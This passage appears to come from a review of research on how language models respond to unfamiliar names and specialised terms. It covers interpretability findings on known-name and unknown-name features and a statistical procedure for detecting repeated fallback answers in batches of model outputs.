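Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they raised the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question. It also declined a question about a famous player. Suppressing the feature greatly reduced refusals. Raising the known-name feature reduced them only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

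The unknown-name feature may also interfere with recall. Some parts of the network retrieve facts by drawing information from the name's tokens, and they draw less from unknown names than from known ones. Increasing the feature's activation made them draw less even from known names. If a real term wrongly activates the feature, the model might therefore fail to recall facts it has learned about that term.

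The researchers had found these features in the base model, before chat training, and suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to use an existing distinction between known and unknown names to decide whether to decline.

### Declining as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, traced which features activated or suppressed others, and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

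Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name. When they gave it a sentence to complete, the model answered "Pickleball". When they posed a question to it as an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. For the question, features related to sport promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly.

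Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant feed directly into the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the model's default. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be active by default when a name appears, strengthen this tendency. When the name is Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers increased the activity of the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

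The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the model lacks the required fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people. Some of the known-name features were weakly active and suppressed the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened these features enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study.

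These examples are selected successes, and tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Do models rely on these features?

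Criticism has focused mainly on the large changes. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, argue that a large enough change may trigger processes that the model doesn't normally use. They repeated the Gemma 2 2B experiments and confirmed that both features distinguish known from unknown names. In random pairs of one known and one unknown name, the known-name feature scored the known name higher about 87% of the time, and the unknown-name feature scored the unknown name higher about 75% of the time. Steering also worked, but its effect nearly vanished when they kept the unknown-name feature within the range it reaches on ordinary text.

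| Change to the unknown-name feature | Effect on how often the model declined |
|---|---|
| Original steering method | From 33% to 79% |
| Raised far beyond its normal range, at the name only | Up 12 percentage points |
| Raised to a high but normal value, at the name only | Up 1.5 points, which could be chance |
| Copied from an unknown name to a matched known one | Up about 3 points, which could be chance |

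The original method also changed the tokens after the name, which probably explains part of the drop from 46 points to 12. For the last row, Che and Li calculated what share of the normal difference between known and unknown names the feature carries:

share = (change in declining after copying the feature) / (normal difference in declining)

The normal difference was 27.7 points, and the feature carried about 12% of it.

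Che and Li ran a test with rare names, which is closer to the problem of specialised terms. They paired common names with rare ones for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the entire hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The useful information therefore lies elsewhere in the hidden state.

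A broader pattern, the average difference between the hidden states of known and unknown names, did better in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying it from unknown to known names reproduced 89% of the normal difference in declining. But removing it from unknown names eliminated only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

Other replications also find that detecting an unfamiliar name is easier than controlling the reply. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much larger model, but steering it did not affect how appropriately the model declined. Removing 200 features at once, however, raised the share of wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced the share of correct answers from 8% to zero.

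*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B's hidden states could be used to separate 50 invented names from 50 real ones perfectly, but the model still made up answers for about 70% of the invented names. The pattern that best separated the names was almost unrelated to the one that produced refusals, with a similarity of 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The tests were small, and the researchers built the refusal pattern from a hand-picked list of words such as "cannot". Still, the results suggest that a model can invent an answer even when its hidden state marks the name as unfamiliar.

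### Not every model declines by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. The test had 784 questions, including 153 on obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen got about two thirds of these 153 wrong and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training ended. Nearly all of those questions mention a year, so the year may have triggered the refusals.

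Llama 3.2 3B had about the same overall accuracy as Qwen, but it declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined about a third. Kazei attributes the difference to training after pretraining. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no similar step in the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma.

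Kazei also steered Qwen towards refusing just before it wrote its first word. At the highest strength, every reply to a question it had previously got wrong began like a refusal, typically with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% of these replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words had about the same effect. This may help explain replies like the one about the "Delta Air train crash", which began with doubt and continued with an invented accident.

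### Refusing for safety and declining for ignorance

Models also decline harmful or private requests, and these refusals share part of their mechanism with refusals of unanswerable requests. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request was unanswerable, for example because it concerned a fictional person, another was unsafe or intrusive, and the other two were acceptable versions of these.

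For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues calculated the average difference in hidden state between the refused and acceptable requests. The two differences had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. A classifier trained only on safety refusals also distinguished unanswerable from answerable requests with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained only on answerability was much less accurate at identifying safety refusals, at 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to each kind appeared mainly in the later layers. The study used only sets that all six models handled as intended, so its results don't show what happens when a model wrongly declines.

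*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and also finds a shared core, with differences between categories. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals caused by a model's limited abilities or an unclear request.

A refusal to classify a drug may come from caution about medical topics, even if the model recognises the name. Counting every refusal as ignorance could therefore overestimate how many terms the model doesn't know.

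### How word parts can make a term look familiar

Common words, such as those in the name Michael Jordan, are often single tokens, but a model may receive a rare term like "levamisole" as several fragments, some of which also occur in other drug names. The network then has to combine the fragments. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word first and the full word later.

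If the model has learned nothing about a word as a whole, it may have only the word's fragments to work with. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) translates hidden states back into tokens to see what a name adds to a sentence. "Tesla" added "alternating current", while invented names added only fragments of themselves.

Splitting a word into fragments doesn't by itself explain why a model fails to understand it. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small models whose weights had been heavily compressed. The models could still use a rare word in a sentence but could no longer define it. Models with larger token vocabularies split fewer words, so they should have kept more definitions if splitting were the main cause, but they did not.

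The closest test on specialised terms used drug names, whose endings often indicate the drug's class. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, replaced the beginning of each real name with an invented one, turning "ampicillin" into "dimicillin". For comparison, they replaced the ending as well, giving "dimiglimto". They then asked ten models to choose each name's meaning from four options: the definition that fitted the original ending, two unrelated definitions, and "non-existent drug".

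The models chose the matching definition more often for names like "dimicillin" than for names like "dimiglimto". Larger models did so more than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more about drug endings. In open questions, two models with medical training often treated even the names without a real ending as drugs. But when Mo and colleagues tried ten different beginnings with each ending on two of the models, few endings worked consistently.

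They also measured how much models rely on the ending of a real name. If p is the probability a model gives to the correct definition, then

ending score = [p(dimicillin) − p(dimiglimto)] / [p(ampicillin) − p(dimiglimto)].

Suppose the probabilities are 75% for "dimicillin", 25% for "dimiglimto" and 90% for "ampicillin". The score is (0.75 − 0.25)/(0.90 − 0.25), or 0.77, so the ending alone accounts for about three quarters of what the model gains from the real name. Mo and colleagues calculated similar scores for the beginning alone and for the beginning and ending together, averaging over ten invented versions of each drug.

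The ending of the drug's name was the main source of information for 206 of 653 real drugs in Qwen2.5 7B and 120 in OLMo 3 7B. The whole name was the main source for 157 drugs in Qwen and 115 in OLMo. Qwen favoured the correct definition about 93% of the time whether its main source was the ending or the whole name, so a correct category doesn't show that a model has learned about that particular drug. Mo and colleagues also found that models sometimes confuse facts about drugs with the same ending and rarely mention that they are relying on the ending.

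Drug names may be an extreme case because the World Health Organization standardises many of their endings. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that language models are much less sensitive than people to the parts of made-up words. Names of landforms or legal concepts might therefore mislead models less than drug names do.

### Applying the account to specialised terms

Together, these findings suggest how a model might handle a request to classify a term. It combines the term's fragments, and its middle layers respond to how familiar the result is. If the model declines by default, familiarity suppresses that default. The model then answers from what it has learned about the term or, if it has learned nothing, from the wording of the question.

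| Request | What the network recognises | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|
| The category of levamisole, for a model that knows the drug | The name | "A drug" |
| The same request, for a model that doesn't | Nothing | The model declines, perhaps with a false denial |
| The category of "dimicillin" | The ending | "An antibiotic" |
| The Gene Ontology number of a well-known cell process | The name, but not the number | An invented or wrong number |

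These predictions are inferences. The studies of known-name and unknown-name features did not test ontology terms, and Mo and colleagues did not measure whether a familiar ending activates a known-name feature. They traced the effect of endings to the early and middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in some of the same layers, but the two mechanisms may still be separate.

Several results fit the predictions. In Jung and Gonen's tests, models invented meanings more often for combinations of real words, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", than for single made-up words. Gemma 2 2B declined 40% of Galeone and colleagues' questions about obviously invented names, such as "Karvistan", but only 13% of those about plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Each group had only 30 questions, and the questions differed in more than the names. As a counterexample, the unknown-name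 feature responded to "20 Angry Men" despite its familiar words.

The prediction that the model will decline is more certain than the prediction that it will falsely say a term does not exist. Claude's "can't answer" features are active both when it lacks information and when it disputes the premise of a question. Che and Li also count "I don't know" and "that doesn't exist" as the same behaviour. None of these experiments explains why a model gives one reply rather than the other.

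A model like Qwen3-1.7B, which answers obscure questions by default, would probably give a category instead of declining. Lindsey and colleagues' analysis of the Michael Jordan question suggests why that category might be generic. Two pathways supported the answer "Basketball". One depended on Jordan, and the other promoted sports in general because the question contained the word "sport". For an unfamiliar term, only the general pathway would remain. That pathway depends on the rest of the question, not the term, so it could favour the same label for hundreds of terms, much like the blind guess that models learn in fine-tuning.

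## How can fallback answers be detected in a batch of outputs?

Someone who checks a model's answers one at a time can easily miss a fallback answer. "A disease" looks reasonable for almost any medical term and becomes suspicious only when the model gives it for hundreds of them. Detecting fallback answers therefore requires comparing answers across the whole list, which a few simple statistics make easier.

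### Measures of diversity

The simplest measure is the number of different answers a model gives divided by the number of terms it is given. Pythia gave 30 different identifiers for 15,543 anatomical terms, a ratio of 0.002, where a perfect model would score 1.

For categories, the ratio is harder to interpret because it depends on the length of the list. A model that uses eight labels scores 0.08 on 100 terms and 0.0008 on 10,000, even if it behaves identically on both. A similar ratio for early chatbots had the same problem. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li et al., 2015) divided the number of different words in a chatbot's replies by the total number of words. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (Csaky et al., 2019) found that this kind of ratio falls as the test set grows, even for replies written by people.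 Two models can therefore be safely compared only on the same list.

The share of replies that give the most common answer is more directly useful. It reveals a single dominant stock answer, but not a model that rotates among several.

Entropy takes all the answers into account:

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a).

H(A) is measured in bits. It is 0 if every reply is the same, 1 if the replies are split evenly between two answers, and 3 if they are split evenly among eight. Raising 2 to the power of H(A) gives the equivalent number of equally common answers.

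These three measures describe diversity across terms. To measure variation within a term, someone has to ask about each term several times. If P(a | t) is the share of replies to term t that give answer a, the average entropy within a term is

H(A|T) = (1/N) Σₜ [−Σₐ P(a | t) log₂ P(a | t)].

Subtracting one entropy from the other gives the mutual information between term and answer:

I(A;T) = H(A) − H(A|T).

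Mutual information measures how much you can learn from an answer about which term the model was given. It is zero exactly when the answers don't depend on the term. Li and colleagues used mutual information to make chatbots less bland. Their original system's top reply to both "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know", so they rescored the candidate replies to favour those specific to the message.

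Mutual information measures how strongly a model's answers depend on the correct labels, not whether the answers are right, so a model that swaps the labels "drug" and "disease" every time scores as well as one that labels every term correctly.

### One hundred terms, ten replies each

The table shows four imaginary models that each answer ten times about each of 100 terms. The values for eight labels are rounded because 100 is not divisible by eight.

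| Behaviour | U/N | Most common answer | H(A) | H(A\|T) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 0.01 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of eight labels at random each time | 0.08 | 13% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses eight labels equally, always the same one for a given term | 0.08 | 13% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always says "does not exist" for 60 terms, and spreads the other 40 evenly over eight labels | 0.09 | 60% | 2.17 | 0 | 2.17 |

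The last model is the realistic one. Its entropy is

H(A) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 8 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.44 + 1.73 = 2.17 bits,

which is as varied as about 4.5 equally common answers. Because it always repeats itself, H(A|T) is 0. A curator who asks about one of the 60 terms ten times gets "does not exist" ten times and may conclude that the model is sure.

Mutual information doesn't expose this model either, because 2.17 bits is a respectable score. A model that correctly classified a list with 60% diseases and eight smaller categories would get exactly the same figure. It helps to look at the answers separately. The information that one answer carries about one term is

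i(a, t) = log₂ [P(a | t) / P(a)],

which is 0.74 bits for "does not exist" and 4.32 bits for each of the eight labels. The average over all replies is 2.17. So the statistic can identify the answer that says least about its terms, but not whether that answer is wrong.

Ten replies per term are also too few to estimate H(A|T) accurately. The usual method treats the observed shares as the true probabilities, which underestimates the entropy because some possible answers don't turn up in a small sample. Statistical theory predicts this, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed it on five models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

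The error matters in the second row of the table. On average, ten random picks from eight labels miss about two labels and have an entropy of only 2.39 bits, not 3, so the random model would appear to have about 0.6 bits of mutual information when it has none. One remedy is to shuffle the 1,000 replies among the terms and recalculate the mutual information. Shuffling removes any real connection between terms and answers, so a model whose mutual information barely exceeds the shuffled value is probably guessing.

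McCabe and colleagues estimate how many different answers a model could give, including those the sample missed. The simplest form of their estimate is kn/(n − f₁), where n is the number of replies, k is the number of different answers, and f₁ is the number of answers that appear only once. For five different answers in ten replies, two of them seen once, the estimate is 50/8, or about six. If all ten replies are the same, the estimate is one, so the method can't detect uncertainty that never shows in the replies.

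When a batch has only one reply per term, H(A|T) is automatically 0 and mutual information equals H(A), so mutual information can't distinguish random labels from knowledge.

### Why checks on single terms miss a stock answer

Most published methods for catching wrong answers examine one question at a time. The best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A program asks the model the same question ten times at temperature 1 and groups the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do. The program then calculates

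SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. If the service doesn't reveal probabilities, the share of replies in each group takes their place. For one term, this is the same calculation as the part of H(A|T) in square brackets.

The method works well when a model gives a different made-up answer each time. When asked about the function of a protein called STARD10, Llama 2 70B connected it at different times with cell growth, cell movement, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and fat metabolism. The high entropy correctly marked the answer as unreliable. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping by meaning. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better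 than guessing.

If Llama had given the same reply all ten times, whether "a protein" or "there is no such protein", the semantic entropy would have been 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, meaning ones that change with the random seed, and they write that it does not help with systematic ones.

Categories create a further difficulty when one contains another. "Antibiotic" implies "drug" but not the reverse, so a strict version of the method would count them as different meanings and treat a model that alternates between them as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case in which the method separated answers giving a full date from those giving only the year.

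Self-consistency also involves repeating the same question, but it uses the replies to choose an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning 40 times and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. The method relies on correct lines of reasoning agreeing with one another more often than incorrect ones do. That is plausible in arithmetic, where there are many ways to go wrong, but less so when a model has no information about a term and tends to give the same label by default.

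A majority vote can create a stock answer. If a model has no information about a list of terms and answers "disease" 70% of the time and "drug" 30% of the time, its single replies vary. But with a majority vote over 40 replies per term, "disease" wins for more than 99% of the terms, and the model looks confident in the final table.

### How common are consistent errors?

Several studies have measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer to one question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same thing. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on general knowledge and school science. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

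Tan and colleagues also tested detection methods on four models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Part of this drop follows from the definition, because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for their lack of variation, while correct answers do sometimes vary. The results for other methods are therefore more informative. The average probability of the answer's tokens also did badly on self-consistent errors, at 0.46 to 0.63. Small classifiers trained on the model's hidden states did better, at 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions were of the same kind, but they also did worse on these errors than on inconsistent ones.

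Other estimates of how often a wrong answer repeats across samples vary with the task. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to questions based on Wikipedia were identical in all ten replies. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. The share of wrong answers for which all the samples fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries.

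The 99% probably overstates how alike the summaries were. Pawar and colleagues grouped replies whose numerical representations were similar enough, and two long summaries can be similar overall but contain different figures. A method that uses the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups had an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, compared with 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy. The replies must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping did not capture.

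Token probabilities can reveal some uncertainty that ten samples miss. If a model gives "disease" a probability of 95%, all ten samples will be "disease" about 60% of the time, but the probability still shows that 5% went to other answers. On 200 finance and law questions, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.51 for semantic entropy. The token-probability score is still far from reliable. Depending on the question set, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers in a single group looked more certain than the typical right answer.

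Models can also be confidently wrong about things they have learned. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the surrounding text, for example by having a child ask for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of those errors had certainty scores above the threshold that best separated certain from uncertain answers. Instruction tuning made this worse. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

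Common misconceptions cause the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored just 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.

To make consistent errors easier to detect, Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned the model on many differently worded versions of each correct answer. This made its replies vary more in meaning, mainly when they were wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B on general knowledge, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on one answer per question raised it to 0.80, so the varied wording accounts for less than half of the gain.

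All of this evidence comes from question answering. These studies show that a model can repeat an error without any sign of doubt, but none of them measured how often the same wrong answer recurred across different questions, so they don't show how many of those errors are stock answers.

### Is a stable answer a memorised one?

Bombieri and colleagues propose stability as a sign that a model has memorised a fact. They ask for the identifier of a concept M times, count the U different answers, and calculate the prediction invariance:

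PI = 1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1).

The score is 1 if every reply gives the same answer and 0 if every reply gives a different one. With ten replies, the score is 0.89 if there are two different answers, whether the split is nine to one or five to five.

They calculated it in three ways. They repeated the same prompt ten times at temperature 0, raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and asked in English, Italian, German, French and Spanish, leaving the concept's name in English. For each ontology, they tested 20 concepts from each of the 50 popularity groups on GPT-3.5, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Pythia-12B. The table shows the rank correlation between the groups' average invariance and their accuracy.

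| Model | Gene Ontology, temperatures | Gene Ontology, languages | ICD-10, temperatures | ICD-10, languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Consistency across repeated runs of the same prompt did not correlate with accuracy, because greedy decoding keeps wrong identifiers as stable as right ones. On the rarest Gene Ontology concepts, changing the temperature made GPT-3.5's answers vary, and changing the language did so to a lesser extent. None of the alternative identifiers was right, so the variation showed that the model did not know the answer but did not help find it.

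The correlations are strong, but they compare averages over groups of 20 concepts, so they don't show how often a stable answer to an individual term is wrong. The test also left out Uberon, the most extreme case of stock answers. A model that replies "disease" to every term at every temperature would have a perfect invariance of 1 without having memorised anything.

Invariance is also less informative for categories than for identifiers. Gene Ontology identifiers have seven digits, so a model that doesn't know one can give many different wrong answers. A model that picks randomly among eight categories will repeat itself by chance and score about 0.46 over ten replies, or about 0.89 if there are only two categories. In the language test, someone must first translate the answers into one language, or "disease", "malattia" and "Krankheit" will count as three different answers.

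A stable answer becomes better evidence of knowledge if few other terms receive it:

| Replies about one term | Few other terms get this answer | Many other terms get this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Probably knowledge, or a consistent invention | A stock answer, or a category that really is common |
| Varying | Probably a new invention each time | Probably a guess among a few favourites |

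Parikh notes that not all commercial providers apply the temperature a user requests. If a provider ignores the setting, Bombieri and colleagues' second test, which varies the temperature, becomes plain repetition.

### A procedure for checking a batch

The first step is to group replies that mean the same thing. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, point out that "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" are diverse but uninformative. Denials are even harder to group by their wording because they usually repeat the term. In the example of 100 terms, suppose that all 60 denials follow the pattern "There is no drug called levamisole", each with its own term. A program that compares exact text will count 68 different answers, none with a share above 5%, and an entropy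 of 5.7 bits, which makes the worst model in the table look like the most diverse.

Replacing each term with a placeholder before comparing the replies solves most of this. Grouping by meaning also requires this step, because "levamisole does not exist" and "Clutterine does not exist" don't imply each other. Denials, plain "I don't know" replies, requests for context and safety refusals should be grouped separately, since they have different causes and only a denial is a claim about the term.

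Automatic grouping needs checking. When Csaky and colleagues clustered lines of dialogue by meaning, the program correctly combined greetings that differed only in a name, but it also put more than 5,000 lines with no shared meaning in one cluster. Parikh's simpler method lowercases words, merges plurals and spelling variants, and keeps only the last word of a long reply. That last step suits one-word answers but would turn "chemical compound" into "compound" and "does not exist" into "exist".

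The next step is to compare the distribution of answers with the expected distribution. An existing ontology may supply the expected share of each answer. Otherwise, an expert can label a random sample of the terms, though 100 labels leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points around a share of 30%.

This example, with invented figures, uses a batch of 1,000 rare terms from a trusted medical vocabulary and two control sets. One control set has 100 well-known terms in the same mix of categories, and the other has 100 pseudo-terms whose parts give no clue to a category.

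| | Disease | Drug | Procedure | "Does not exist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for the rare terms | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Replies to the rare terms | 55% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Replies to the well-known terms | 31% | 49% | 20% | 0% |
| Replies to the pseudo-terms | 63% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

An entropy check alone would not flag this batch, because the replies to the rare terms have an entropy of 1.60 bits, slightly more than the 1.49 bits of a perfect set of answers. The distance between the first two rows, calculated as half the sum of their absolute differences, is a better guide. It is 0.5 here, so at least half of the replies must be wrong if the expected shares are right.

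The controls help to explain why. The model classifies well-known terms almost perfectly, so it can do the task and use all three labels. Its replies to the rare terms are much more like its replies to the pseudo-terms. A mixture of 75% of the pseudo-term row and 25% of the well-known row reproduces them almost exactly, which suggests that the model treats about three quarters of the rare terms the way it treats the pseudo-terms. This estimate is rough because real rare names often contain clues that the pseudo-terms were chosen to lack, and the rare terms that the model recognises may have a different mix of categories from the well-known terms.

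Controls should go through the same prompt as the rest of the batch. If the prompt contains many terms, the controls should be scattered among them, since the answers to neighbouring terms may influence one another.

The last step is to read the most common answers together with the terms that received them. For each answer, work out how often it is right and compare that with how common the category is:

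lift = (share of correct replies among those saying "disease") / (share of diseases in the list).

A lift of 1 means that the label gives no information about the term, even though some of the replies are correct. In the imaginary batch, if the mixture is accurate, about 40% of the "disease" replies will be right. The lift is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3, so the replies mix a little knowledge with many stock answers. A perfect model would have a lift of 3.3.

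Reading the outputs also reveals stock answers that nobody would think to search for. In the medical coding study, nearly all the models overused the billing code for an obscure urine test, which a search for broad labels would have missed.

If the batch has several replies per term, the raw count of an answer can mislead. An answer that appears 100 times might come from ten terms that always receive it or from 100 terms that each received it once. Csaky and colleagues' measure separates the two cases by calculating the entropy of the inputs behind a reply:

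H(T | a) = −Σ P(t | a) log₂ P(t | a).

An answer spread evenly over ten terms has an entropy of 3.3 bits, and one spread evenly over 100 terms has 6.6. In dialogue data, replies like "I don't know" scored high because they followed many different remarks. Entropy also rises with how often an answer appears, so a high score is a reason to inspect the answer but doesn't prove that it is a fallback.

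A second model can help check the suspicious terms. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Disagreement between two models is therefore a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because models also share some stock answers, including that urine test.

### False alarms

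Repeated answers are correct when all the terms belong to the same category. If all 1,000 terms are drugs and the model labels each one "drug", the most common answer has a 100% share, and the entropy and mutual information are both 0. The lift is 1, because the model's labels and a constant guess of "drug" are both 100% accurate. A model that answers "drug" to everything would produce the same results, and more sampling would not distinguish the two models.

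A model that labels every term in a list of obscure drugs as "drug" gets a perfect score whether it recognises the terms or is giving a fallback answer. Adding 50 diseases and 50 procedures that are about as obscure as the drugs can separate the two cases. If the model labels most of the added terms correctly, its answers depend on the terms. If it calls them drugs as well, its perfect score on the original list was luck. The added terms need to be obscure because a model may recognise asthma and still answer "drug" for everything unfamiliar.

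A small set of categories causes a milder version of the same effect. WordNet's four types limit the entropy to 2 bits, and on a list of 1,000 words even a perfect classifier has a U/N of 0.004. Lists in hierarchical or alphabetical order can also mislead someone who checks only the first page, because neighbouring entries are often related. Checking a random sample avoids this problem.

A high share of "does not exist" replies may be correct if the list is full of misread words, for example because it comes from old scanned documents. The same share would be alarming for a list copied from a current ontology. Checking a few of the denied terms by hand can help show whether the model is at fault.

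Sometimes a stock answer comes from the program that extracts categories from the model's longer replies. The program may insert a default such as "other" whenever it can't read a category, or cut a reply off after the first few words. In the finished table, these errors look exactly like the model's own fallback answers. Comparing 20 or 30 rows with the original replies is usually enough to find them.

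## How can a fallback answer be told apart from a real gap in knowledge?

When a model labels levamisole "a disease", as it does hundreds of other rare terms, the reply is probably a fallback answer. But this doesn't show whether the model lacks the information or has it and fails to use it. The same reply can have any of three causes.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What a user might see with levamisole |
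|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | The model doesn't hold the information | Every version of the question produces a guess |
| Recall failure | The model holds the information, but the question doesn't bring it out | The model answers correctly after first writing down related facts |
| Blocked answer | The model can retrieve the information, but the wording, the label list or a habit of refusing keeps it out of the reply | The model describes the drug correctly in general conversation, but denies that it exists when asked to classify it |

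A recall failure is hard to distinguish from a blocked answer, since rewording the question can fix both. Wrong answers can't prove that a model lacks the information, because a different question might have worked. It is easier to establish that the model has the information, since one correct answer can show this, provided it wasn't luck.

### Knowing the concept but not the code

A model can also know some things about a term and not others. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the identifiers of 18,988 terms for signs and symptoms and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of cells. They instructed the models to return only a code in the right format, which ruled out "I don't know" as an answer.

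| | Signs and symptoms | Parts of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Correct, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Share of terms that curators had never used in annotation | 40.4% | 54.4% |
| Correct among those unused terms | 0.3% | 0.4% |

We can calculate from these figures that the models got about 15% of the used symptom terms and 36% to 39% of the used cell terms right. Exposure explains only part of the results, since the models also did better on symptom codes that begin with 000, perhaps because they split such codes into predictable pieces. But for the unused terms, a knowledge gap is by far the most likely cause of the errors.

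That gap is in the model's knowledge of the code, and it may still know the concept. In PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, the average symptom name had about 30,900 hits, compared with 1.1 for the average symptom code. Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, found that GPT-4's success with symptom codes correlated at 0.33 with how often the code appeared in the archive and at only 0.03 with how often the name did. A wrong code is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't recognise the term.

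Hier and colleagues write that models often fail to give the code even when they understand the concept, but they didn't test understanding, so we can't conclude that the models understood most of these terms. Do and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 wrote detailed, accurate definitions of rare terms and then invented their codes. This shows that a model can define a term correctly and still invent its code, but not how often that happens.

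Rare diseases provide a better measurement of uneven knowledge. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the main symptoms and causal genes of 10,892 diseases. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found more than 60% of the known genes. For symptoms, they divided the number that the model's list shared with the expert list by the number of different symptoms in the two lists combined. The median was below 0.10 for all six models. For example, if an expert list has 15 symptoms and a model's has 10, sharing two gives 2/23, or 0.09.

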